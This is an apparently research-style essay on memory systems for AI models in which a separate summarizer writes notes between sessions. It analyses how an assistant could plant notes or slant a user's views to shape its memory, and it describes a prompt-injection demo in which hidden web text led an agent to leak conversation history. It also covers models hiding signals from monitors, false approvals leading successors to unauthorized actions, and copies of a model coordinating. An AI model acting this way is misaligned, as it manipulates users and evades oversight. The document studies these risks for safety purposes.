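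With a separate summarizer, the assistant also can't choose when to write a memory. If it wrote its own, it might save "going to Porto" halfway through the first session, and ten minutes later the user might mention that her sister hates the idea. The assistant would then have to notice that the note was wrong and correct it. A summarizer that runs after the session reads the objection along with the recommendation. But the assistant can't decide to record a session early, or to skip recording one that went badly.

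An assistant with full access to its store can also delete an entry, such as a user's instruction to always ask before spending money, and the next session will have no sign that the entry existed. Under the strict definition, the assistant can only say something that might lead the summarizer to drop the entry. It could claim that the instruction no longer applies, but the user or an auditor could find that claim in the transcript.

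Finally, in ordinary chat, the assistant can no longer save notes that the user never sees. Any note it leaves for the summarizer has to appear in the transcript, most of which the user reads as it happens. This protection is weaker for agents that do long tasks, because their transcripts can contain hundreds of tool calls, with code comments and messages to other programs, and few users read them all. The summarizer could pass on text from those calls that the user could have read but didn't.

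### What the separation leaves

The assistant can still affect the summary through what it emphasizes, because the summarizer can judge what is important only from the transcript. If the assistant mentions Porto in six replies and Lisbon in one, and ends with a firm recap, the summarizer has reason to treat Porto as the main subject of the conversation. This doesn't depend on any particular sentence appearing in the summary. Such influence is also hard to object to, because good advice emphasizes what is important.

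The assistant can also affect what the user says. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the assistant's turns to the user's turns, which lead to the store. Suppose the assistant asks, "Porto sounds like the better fit, doesn't it?" and the user replies, "I suppose so." The summarizer may write that the user prefers Porto. That entry has a real basis in her reply, but the opinion came from the assistant. A summarizer that read only the user's messages might do even worse, because it would see her agreement without the leading question.

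Scoring only the current session doesn't solve this problem. If the reward depends on how satisfied the user is at the end, the assistant's turns can affect the reward through the user's opinions within that one session. The test of Everitt and colleagues then allows an incentive to shape those opinions, as it does for the recommendation system. Even if the assistant isn't trying to influence its memory, it can get the user to feel that Porto was a good choice, and the summarizer will carry that feeling into later sessions.

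Everitt and colleagues would fix the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. A memory system could similarly give more weight to what the user said before the assistant made its recommendation. But if the assistant is right about Porto and changes the user's mind with good reasons, a record of her original view will be out of date. It is hard to specify which changes of mind a memory should keep, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate.

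The summarizer may also follow text in the transcript as an instruction instead of summarizing it. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Bedrock Agents. The researchers built a travel chatbot with memory switched on and got it to read a web page containing hidden text. Instructions from the page ended up in the stored summary of the session, and in later sessions the chatbot followed them and silently sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. The user saw nothing unusual in the session when the chatbot read the page.

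Bedrock adds the summary to the instructions that govern the agent in later sessions. The summarizer had therefore given text from a stranger's web page the same standing as the developer's own prompt. The researchers had left Amazon's optional filters, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon told them that the filters, with a policy against prompt attacks, mitigate the problem easily and effectively. Unit 42 agrees that the fault isn't specific to Bedrock, but says no complete solution to prompt injection exists. Its parent company sells products that defend against such attacks. A proof of concept also can't show how often the attacks would succeed.

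In that demonstration, an outsider wrote the instructions, and the assistant didn't repeat them in its reply. The demonstration shows that a separate summarizer can pass on text that controls what later sessions do. The summarizer receives the assistant's replies in the same record as the web page, so the same failure is at least possible with text the assistant wrote. The demonstration doesn't show that an assistant could cause this failure itself, or that one would try.

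### How much a summary can carry

A limit on the length of the summary puts a ceiling on all of these effects. A language model writes in tokens, which it picks from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 2^17 (131,072) entries, each token can carry at most 17 bits, a bit being the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A summary of 200 tokens can therefore carry at most

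200 × 17 = 3,400 bits

Suppose instead that the summarizer can only fill in a form with ten fields, each with eight options. Each field carries at most 3 bits, so the form carries at most 30. The next session's memory then has at most 2^30 possible values, or about a billion, however the assistant phrases its turns.

The user's own facts take up part of this capacity, so the assistant's share is usually smaller. A 200-token note that the assistant saved itself would also carry at most 3,400 bits, but the assistant could use almost all of them. With a summarizer, it can use only the distinctions that survive the rewriting, and empowerment measures how many bits those provide. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can choose freely among N distinguishable results has log2 N. If the summarizer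 turns a hundred ways of recommending Porto into the same line, the assistant's choice among them gives it no control over the store.

Ordinary transcripts can make this control look smaller than it is. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks at random, its actions carry less than a tenth of a bit about the result. Its empowerment is still one bit, because it could choose the unusual action half the time. Similarly, if 99 of the assistant's possible replies lead to "undecided" and one leads to "leaning towards Porto", a developer who samples typical conversations will rarely see the assistant's wording make a difference, even though a model that knew about the exception could produce it at any time.

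The ceiling also depends on whether the system keeps old summaries. If each session overwrites a single form, the next session never reads more than 30 bits. If the system keeps every form and loads them all, the forms from fifty sessions can hold 1,500 bits, and an assistant could spread a longer message across them.

An assistant's influence over its future inputs can be important even if it amounts to only a few bits. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* links higher empowerment to higher expected reward, but only by assuming that rewards are uniformly distributed, which is far from true for the contents of a memory. Suppose one field in the form records how often the user wants the assistant to ask before spending her money, from "always" to "never". It carries 3 bits, the same as a field for her favourite cuisine. An assistant that could change only that field from "always"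 to "never" would have very little control in the information-theoretic sense, but it could then spend all her money without asking.

Thirty bits are enough to pick out one file from a billion, so if later sessions can open files that the assistant has written elsewhere, a short code in the form could also lead them to a message of any length.

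## How training the summarizer can link one session to the next

Training that scores an assistant only on the current session gives it no incentive to plan for the next one, unless results from later sessions affect training in some other way. They can do so through the summarizer's own training or through how a developer chooses which model to release.

### Hidden incentives

An assistant with memory changes its own later inputs. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift: a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions will encounter fewer collisions if it works. The worrying cases are those in which a system could score better by causing a shift its designers don't want, and only some detail of the training method keeps it from learning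 to do so. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, meaning that the system wouldn't learn the behaviour however long it trained.

In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, it can predict the first number exactly at the next step, though its error is larger now. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which responds only to the current error, passed the test by guessing near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added the outer process from the daily game of taking and giving, copying the best of many programs over the worst. In large populations, programs often accepted a larger error now to make the next step easier, although the error measure had not changed.

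They suggest two causes, and control experiments that isolated each one also produced failures. One is that the outer process evaluates learners over a longer span than their own updates cover. The other is mistaken credit, which also explains why Q-learning sometimes learned to give in the daily game without an outer process. An agent that mostly repeats its last action usually gives on days when it receives 10 points for having given the day before, and usually takes on days when it doesn't. The 10 points therefore count mostly toward its running average for giving, even though taking would have earned 1 point more on every one of those days.

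A developer can build an outer process like this by accident. Suppose a company trains several versions of an assistant, scores each on single sessions, and releases the one whose users are happiest after a month. That comparison favors versions whose early sessions left notes that make users happier later, whether those notes are good or manipulative.

Carlsmith's two senses of "episode" refer to different lengths of time here. The company treats one session as the episode, but a version that ignores everything after the session loses the comparison, so the incentivized episode is closer to a month. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith also assumes that developers keep scoring and updating models on conversations with users after release, in which case training has no clear end date either.

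### Two sessions, four ways to train

Suppose the traveller asks for help with her trip, and a plain answer scores 1.0. The assistant could add a planted note, meant more for the summarizer than for her, such as "Since you trust my choices, I'll pick the guesthouse next time." The note is clutter, so the answer scores 0.9. If the summarizer stores the note, the next session scores 0.8 because it is faster, with no questions for her to answer. If not, the next session scores 0.5.

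Let p be the probability that the summarizer stores the note. Over both sessions, the planted note earns an expected 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3p, and the plain answer earns 1.0 + 0.5. Planting comes out ahead when

1.4 + 0.3p > 1.5

which means p > 1/3. Whether the assistant has any reason to care about that sum depends on how the developer trains the two models.

| Training | What the summarizer learns | Assistant's training score, plain / planted | Better answer for the assistant |
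|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer frozen, assistant scored per session | Nothing; p stays where it was | 1.0 / 0.9 | Plain |
| Summarizer rewarded for accuracy, assistant scored per session | To drop the note, or to record it as the assistant's claim | 1.0 / 0.9 | Plain |
| Summarizer rewarded for the next session's score, assistant scored per session | To store the note, since that earns 0.8 and not 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.9 | Plain |
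| One reward for both models, summed over both sessions | To store the note | 1.5 / 1.7 | Planted |

A frozen summarizer can still be unsafe. It might store nine out of ten planted notes (p = 0.9). The assistant gains nothing from that as long as its score covers only the current session, but if a developer later counts the next session too, the assistant would have a reason to plant notes.

Rewarding the summarizer for accuracy helps here, because a grader can compare the summary with the transcript before the second session starts. If the traveller never said that she trusts the assistant's choices, the grader should mark down a summary that claims she did. If this pushes p below a third, planting lowers the expected total reward, even for an assistant that collects reward from both sessions. An accurate summarizer therefore gives some protection against a mistake in how the developer scores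 the assistant.

When the summarizer is rewarded with the next session's score, it has the longer horizon instead of the assistant. Because it writes the store, it could invent the line about trust itself, without a planted note, and get the same 0.8. The assistant still scores best by answering plainly, and if the two models are separate networks with separate updates, the summarizer's training should not change that. The developer then has a summarizer with an incentive to mislead and an assistant without one, which may or may not be an improvement.

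The mistaken credit from the daily game could still make planting look better than it should. Suppose that, over a long run of sessions, a stored note raises the next session's score by 0.3 and planting lowers the current session's score by 0.1. If the summarizer always stores the note, an assistant that always plants averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per session, and one that never plants averages 0.5. A learner that only compares these averages will favor planting. Krueger and colleagues' agent couldn't see what state it was in, but an assistant reads its memory. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Those answers all start from the same notes, so the comparison shows the 0.1 loss from planting. The company that picks a version after a month lacks this safeguard because its versions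 start from different notes.

### One set of weights in both roles

Things change if the summarizer and the assistant are the same network under different prompts. Write θ for the shared weights, J(θ) for the summarizer's expected reward from the next session, and q(θ) for the probability that the assistant plants a note. A training step for the summarizer moves θ a small distance η in the direction that raises J. To a first approximation, the assistant's behaviour then changes by

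Δq ≈ η ∇q · ∇J

where ∇q and ∇J are the directions in which q and J rise fastest. The change is zero only if those two directions are at right angles, and nothing guarantees that they are. The assistant's own reward doesn't appear in the formula at all. A developer could score the assistant on single sessions with great care and still change how it writes, by training the summarizer.

The test for instrumental control incentives would not detect this change, because the assistant itself would gain nothing from it. The change is a side effect of an update made for another purpose.

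The formula doesn't determine the sign of Δq, so the argument becomes speculative here. The hypothesis is that a model that learns, as summarizer, to keep notes that make the next session go well will develop a general tendency to write such notes, including as assistant. The training studies discussed below did not measure this. Because the two prompts are very different, the network might instead learn to treat the two jobs separately. Or it might learn only that a clear recap is useful, which would be harmless and make the assistant more accurate.

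If the assistant's training continues, its own updates will discourage planting, since planting lowers the current session's reward by 0.1. That pressure disappears if the developer stops training the assistant but keeps tuning the summarizer, or if the planted line is too subtle to reduce the reward. Researchers could settle the matter fairly inexpensively by training only the summarizer's role on next-session reward, counting planted notes in the assistant's answers before and after, and repeating the experiment with two separate networks as a control.

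### How researchers train summarizers now

Published methods tend to reward the writer of a memory for how well a reader uses it. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) trains a Memory Manager that goes through a conversation turn by turn and, for each new fact, adds an entry, rewrites one, deletes one or does nothing. A second model, the Answer Agent, then answers a question from the updated store. The Manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The Manager trains first, with the Answer Agent frozen. The Answer Agent then trains on the same kind of reward, with the Manager frozen.

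Yan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in each role and only 152 training questions. A judging model accepted 62.7% of the system's answers as correct, compared with 45.7% for Mem0, the strongest existing system in the comparison. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 45.0, compared with 30.4 for Mem0. When they left the Answer Agent untrained, the judge accepted only 47.8% of answers, which suggests that much of the gain came from better reading of the store rather than better writing.

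The paper's examples show what a reward like this teaches. When a man who had a dog named Buddy adopted a second dog, Scout, an untrained manager deleted its record of Buddy, while the trained one recorded both dogs. In another conversation, the trained manager wrote that a woman was allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches". Cockroaches aren't reptiles, but the paper presents this record as a success because the untrained manager had discarded more of what she said. A reward based on answered questions can't penalize an error that no question touches.

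Memory-R1 therefore belongs with the summarizers that earn reward from later use, but its reward checks answers against known facts. A false note about the user's trust would raise that score only if it happened to help with a factual question. The danger is greater if the later session is scored on the user's satisfaction, which a false note can raise directly. The conversations are also between two people, with no assistant, so the Manager never processed a sentence that a model had written to influence what was remembered. Yan and colleagues describe training both agents jointly as a promising next step. That would be close to the summed reward in the example, except that the Answer Agent writes nothing that the Manager later reads.

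Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *COMEM*, reward a summarizer for leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged. Their summarizer, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, condenses the earlier steps of a coding task while a much larger agent keeps working, so its summaries serve the running task and not a later session. The researchers first let the agent work with its full history and record its action a* at each step. Then the same agent, frozen, sees only a candidate summary s and its most recent steps, and takes an action â. The summarizer's reward is how similar the two actions are:

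R(s) = sim(â, a*)

The summarizer's training doesn't take into account whether the agent completes the task. On 500 software issues, the smallest of three agents resolved 29.9% with summaries from the untrained model, 41.0% with summaries from the trained one and 40.4% with its full history. Supervised training alone raised the rate to 39.8%, and reinforcement learning added the rest. The two larger agents did worse with the untrained model's summaries than with no summary. Training added 4 to 9 points but left both about 6 points short of their results with full history. The agents ran 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast with summaries as with full history.

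This reward protects the assistant's influence over itself, though it carries nothing back from a later session. The recorded action comes from an agent that has read all its own earlier messages word for word. If one of those messages was a planted note that changed what the agent did next, the summarizer gets a higher reward for preserving the note's effect than for dropping it. Adapting the method to memory across sessions would therefore train the summarizer to let the assistant's words through.

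*mem-agent* (2025) gives both jobs to one network, also a version of Qwen3-4B, which reads and edits its own notes in text files. It was trained with reinforcement learning on three tasks: finding information in the files, updating them, and asking for clarification when a request is unclear or contradicts them. *mem-agent* describes how its benchmark scores an update but leaves the details of training to a later report. The model first edits the files. In a second run it looks the information up, and OpenAI's o3 judges whether the new fact appears in the reply. If training used the same score, nothing was frozen, and one set of weights learned to write notes that it could later use.

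The overall score on the 57-task benchmark rose from 39.3% to 75.0%, and the score on updates rose from 0 to 72.7% (8 of 11 tasks). Claude Opus 4.1, a far larger model, also scored 0 on updates, and the developers suspect a problem with the tool for editing files. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the trained model learning to use that tool.

### Approval in place of outcomes

A developer may want notes that help later sessions without letting any model profit from how those sessions turn out. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that aims at this combination. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, score each step an agent takes on its immediate result, r_I, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, r_A:

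r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Training never credits a step with rewards that arrive after it. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be good. Farquhar and colleagues use the test for instrumental control incentives to prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its present state and its two present rewards, but not any later state or reward.

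In the two-session example, each session would be one step, and the overseer would read the first transcript without waiting for the second. Suppose a short recap of what the traveller said loses 0.05 for clutter but gains 0.1 from the overseer because whoever helps her next will need it. The recap then scores 1.05, more than the plain answer. The line about trusting the assistant stays at 0.9 because nothing she said supports it, so it gets no approval bonus. An overseer could reward the summarizer in the same way, by judging whether its notes would help a competent assistant. Unlike a pure accuracy reward, this would teach the summarizer which of many true things are worth keeping.

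One experiment in *MONA* has nearly the structure of a memory system. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data is built so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite. It described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions got much worse, confirming that it used the hidden signal. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made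 no difference.

Freezing the model that reads the notes doesn't always prevent hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval for the rewrite. The signal in the tone came back, because the frozen model also responded to tone. This is directly relevant to Memory-R1, whose Manager earns its reward by running a frozen reader, and to a lesser degree to COMEM, which runs one for a single action. Neither setup contains anything comparable to a forbidden fact that gives away the right answer, so I wouldn't read the loan result as evidence that those summarizers have learned hidden signals. But the loan model learned one even though it wasn't obviously built to.

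For a memory system, MONA would first require approval that doesn't depend on what happens in the next session. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be. It is less safe for the overseer to simulate the rest of the task with the AI itself, which loses most of MONA's benefit. Actually running the rest of the task is ordinary reinforcement learning. A grader who reads the notes and guesses their value is near the safe end, but a grader model that learned its standards from users' later ratings would make approval depend on outcomes again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) treats how this dependence affects MONA's safety guarantees as a critical open question.

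The rule would also have to cover every signal that reaches the assistant's weights. If the assistant shares its weights with a summarizer rewarded with the next session's score, applying MONA only to the assistant's own training won't remove the side effects of the summarizer's updates. Choosing between versions of the assistant by how satisfied their users are after a month would also bring back the longer episode.

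MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step. If a whole session is one step, the assistant still has an incentive to talk the traveller into Porto. Agents that work for hours would need steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate.

The drawback is that the overseer won't approve some notes that would have helped, because nobody could see in advance why they would. The overseer's forecasts don't have to be perfect, though. Farquhar and colleagues tested noisy approval in a grid game where the agent could block a camera and get rewarded twice for one job. They still found settings that gave the intended behaviour by letting the agent look a few steps ahead, but looking further ahead made cheating more likely. They think current systems probably don't need MONA and recommend improving monitoring first. They also warn that the method removes only the incentive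 that reinforcement learning supplies, so a model that favoured planting notes for some other reason could keep favouring it.

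## What changes when the summarizer shares the assistant's weights

Suppose neither model learns anything further, the assistant's score covers only the current session, and the assistant can reach the memory store only through the transcript. This avoids all of these training problems, but the separation might still fail if the summarizer is the same network as the assistant. The summarizer might favour text in its own style or miss mistakes it would have made itself. The two copies might also cooperate without exchanging messages.

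### Degrees of separateness

Developers call a summarizer "separate" in at least four different situations.

| Summarizer | What it shares with the assistant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new prompt | Everything the network learned in training | Most compaction, where an agent summarizes its own earlier work |
| Same base model, tuned separately | Everything learned before the two versions split | The two agents in Memory-R1 |
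| Different model, same laboratory | Probably much of the training data and many of the methods | Codex's reported default summarizers, when the assistant is another OpenAI model |
| Different laboratory | Much of the same public text, and perhaps some of each other's output | The same default summarizers, when the user runs another company's model |

A summarizer that shares all of the assistant's weights is still a different agent. It has different instructions, it starts with an empty context, and it doesn't see any private reasoning that the software leaves out of the transcript. The network can behave quite differently in the two roles, just as a model can be harsh about its own essay when someone asks it for criticism. But it has the same knowledge, gaps and habits of phrasing in both.

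Tuning the two models separately removes the training link described above, but both models keep what they learned before the split. Outsiders usually can't tell how much two models from one laboratory have in common, because laboratories rarely publish their training data.

A separate summarizer also tends to be less capable than the assistant, because developers often choose a smaller, cheaper model to write summaries. If the summaries get worse, the cause may be the model's lower ability rather than the loss of shared weights. This makes most of the comparisons below hard to interpret.

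### Favouritism

A summarizer might give more credit to text generated by its own weights. In the Porto example, it might rely more on the assistant's case for Porto than on the user's hesitation, and write that she is leaning towards Porto.

The early evidence comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which was better and, in a separate test, which one it had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy.

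Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognition leads to preference. After 500 examples, both models did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, though the researchers say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. When they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

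A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of three strong outside models. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers a win rate 21.6 percentage points higher than the outside judges did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B gave its own a rate only 0.4 points higher. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the outside judges gave them 54.5%.

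Later work found the same variation. In *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, and some underrated them by as much as 38%. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. They define the bias as a tendency to favour or disfavour one's own outputs. If the assistant runs on a model that disfavours its own text, a summarizer with the same weights might judge the assistant's words more harshly than one with different weights would.

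These results don't give developers a simple rule for choosing a fair model. Chen and colleagues found that larger models were generally fairer to others, but Yang and colleagues found that several of the most capable models were strongly biased towards themselves. The two groups tested different models with different measures, so both findings may be right.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports systematic bias in how models assess their own summaries. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B sometimes chose its own news summary over GPT-3.5's when judges from three other model families preferred GPT-3.5's. Adjusting the model's internal activations reversed up to 97% of these choices, but the most effective adjustments also reversed between 47% and 93% of the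 choices in which the model had been right to prefer its own summary.

Buying the summarizer from another company may not help much, because models often prefer model-written text, even when a different model wrote it. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two advertisements for the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which to choose. GPT-4 chose its own version 87% to 88% of the time. Mixtral-8x22B, made by Mistral, chose GPT-4's version 95% to 96% of the time. Human research assistants who didn't know who had written the advertisements chose GPT-4's only 28% of the time, although this was a small and informal comparison. With abstracts of scientific papers, the research assistants tended to prefer GPT-4's, as the models did, so the models' preference there might have been justified.

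Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found a similar pattern when they asked nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters to compare model-written and human summaries of articles. All nine rarely chose the human summary, and even the larger judges favoured summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model. Eight of the nine preferred the model-written summary more strongly when the two summaries had less wording in common.

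There is also some evidence that models favor output from other models made by the same laboratory. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that accept images as well as text, and found a positive bias in nine of the 12 pairings in which one Qwen-based model judged another's output.

Much of a model's bias towards its own answers may come from their familiar style. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sets of answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias towards itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias of both. If familiarity is the whole cause, switching to another supplier's summarizer helps only if the assistant's style is less familiar to it.

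All of these studies asked models to choose between two texts that do the same job. A summarizer writes a new text from one transcript, in which the user's doubts and the assistant's advice aren't competing versions of the same thing. It could think the case for Porto excellent and still record that the user hasn't decided. We therefore can't use a judge's 20-point bias to predict how many extra sentences a summarizer would write about the assistant's views.

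A summarizer also doesn't need to recognise the assistant's style to favour its turns, because the transcript labels who wrote each turn and any chat model has learned to speak as "the assistant". If the label matters more than the style, as it did in one of the tests by Panickssery and colleagues, a summarizer from another laboratory could favour the assistant's turns as readily as a copy of the assistant would. That is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by swapping the labels in a summarizer's transcripts.

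### Common blind spots

A separate summarizer can also catch the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the traveller says late in the conversation that her sister will pay her own way, but the assistant goes on treating 1,500 euros as the budget for both of them. A summarizer that takes the remark into account will record the budget correctly, but if it makes the same mistake as the assistant, later sessions will start from a budget of 1,500 euros for two.

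The benefit of a separate summarizer depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the assistant. If each model misreads one transcript in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread only one in a hundred. If the summarizer misreads exactly the same transcripts as the assistant, one in ten will leave a false memory, and the second reading won't help. Two copies of the same network with different prompts should fall somewhere in between.

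Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. In its tests, judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, which extends the findings on self-preference to models that are similar to the judge but not identical.

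Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied this problem in a memory store. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, answered factual questions, graded its own answers, and saved answers and grades for later use. It marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct. The researchers then had other graders check the store. They compared each grader's errors with the agent's by calculating

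b = r − U and ν = V − U

where r is the agent's grade, V is the other grader's, and U is the truth. A useful second grader has a V that follows U closely and a ν unrelated to b.

| Grader | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Correlation of its grades with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, prompted to be adversarial | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
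| A checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 |

Switching from Anthropic's model to a strong one from OpenAI barely reduced the correlation between errors. Part of that correlation comes from the measure. b and ν subtract the same U, so two unrelated graders would also show some correlation if neither was very accurate. But the practical result doesn't depend on the measure. Correcting the store with GPT-5.4's grades raised the correlation between stored grades and the truth only from 0.22 to 0.32, while using the checker that looked up evidence raised it to 0.81.

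A summarizer is in a better position than these graders to catch the assistant misreporting what the user said, because it can check the transcript. If the assistant claims that Lisbon has no good vegetarian restaurants, the transcript has nothing to check that against, and a copy of the assistant probably believes it too. The summarizer can still limit the damage by recording the claim as something the assistant said, which doesn't require knowing whether it is true.

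A summarizer that shares the assistant's weights can also repeat the assistant's mistakes about what the transcript supports. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied agents that summarize their own work so that a fresh copy can continue the task. Each task came with a list of which actions needed approval, so Chu could identify summaries that invented a requirement. On new tasks, this happened in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. In 46 of an earlier set of 64 such summaries, the agent had already reasoned that the action might need approval, and the same model then recorded that guess as a requirement.

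The opposite error, a false approval, was rarer but led to unauthorized actions. Successors took such actions in 24 of 120 runs when their summary contained a false approval, and in 7 of 120 when Chu replaced the false sentences with filler. Chu pooled these runs after seeing the results, and nearly all the false approvals came from one model. These runs used the same model as agent, summarizer and successor, so the study can't show whether a different summarizer would have caught the errors.

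In another example, Chu looked for invented rules by having two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the record supported the suspect summaries. The copies agreed closely with each other, with a kappa between 0.82 and 1.00 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). On 60 of these items, Chu's verdicts agreed with theirs at a kappa of only 0.38. A second human reader, who checked 30 of the 60, agreed with Chu at 0.81. Both humans found more unsupported claims than the copies did. The sample is small and Chu knew the hypotheses, but the copies' agreement clearly didn't prove that they were right.

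In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from about 12%. This worked only if the two models came from the same base model or closely matched ones. The finding is easy to misapply as a reason not to let a copy of the model read the assistant's words.

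But the second model picked up the trait by training on the numbers. When Cloud and colleagues placed the same data in a model's prompt, the trait didn't carry over. A summarizer reads transcripts without updating its weights, so the finding doesn't apply to ordinary summarizing. It would apply if a developer fine-tuned the summarizer on text the assistant had written, or fine-tuned the next assistant on the summaries. In those cases, using a different base model would offer real protection.

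### Cooperation between copies

Researchers have found that models can sometimes pass information to each other in ordinary-looking text without a monitor noticing, and this may be easier for two copies of the same model than for two different models. The last argument against sharing weights is that an assistant and its copy could work towards the same result without any hidden text, because each predicts that the other will do its part.

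The argument has three premises:

1. The assistant cares what happens in later sessions.
2. It predicts that a copy of itself will write the summary.
3. It treats the copy's choice as tied to its own, so that deciding to cooperate makes it more likely that the copy does too.

The earlier example of the planted note shows how this might work. Suppose the assistant slants its answer towards Porto instead, and the scores are the same as before. Over both sessions, slanting has a higher expected score than answering plainly only if there is more than a one in three chance that the summarizer records the slant as the traveller's own view. An assistant that puts the chance at 20% expects a total of 1.46 from slanting and 1.5 from answering plainly, so it answers plainly.

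With the third premise added, the assistant reasons that if it is the kind of model that slants its answers, its copy will probably go along with it. It therefore puts the chance of the copy going along at 80% if it slants, which makes slanting worth 1.64. The transcript contains no request to the summarizer, and a reader would see only a somewhat one-sided recommendation.

#### Objections to the premises

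The first premise, that the assistant cares about later sessions, goes against what its training is meant to produce. Training on single-session scores doesn't reward the assistant for caring about later sessions, although it doesn't guarantee indifference, as Carlsmith's gold coins example shows. The summarizer must also be willing to help. It has the same weights, but it is prompted to write an accurate record, and a model's aims may depend on the role its prompt assigns.

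The second premise depends on what the assistant has learned about the system. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's compaction prompts. They request a summary "for another LLM that will resume the task", and the successor reads that "another language model" began the work. The two are usually the same model, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). A model that believed the prompt would not think it was dealing with a copy of itself. In ordinary chat, the assistant may have no information about the summarizer.

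The third premise is part of an old dispute in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do almost always find the million. A model deciding whether to cooperate with its copy faces a similar choice, because its decision may be good evidence of the copy's decision without causing it.

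The tie is also weaker here than in the standard example of two copies playing the same game, because the assistant is deciding how to answer a traveller and the summarizer is deciding how to describe a conversation. A model that slants its travel advice might still write honest notes. To change the assistant's decision in the example, the tie has to raise the chance from 20% to more than a third, which is a lot to infer from one's own behaviour in a different task.

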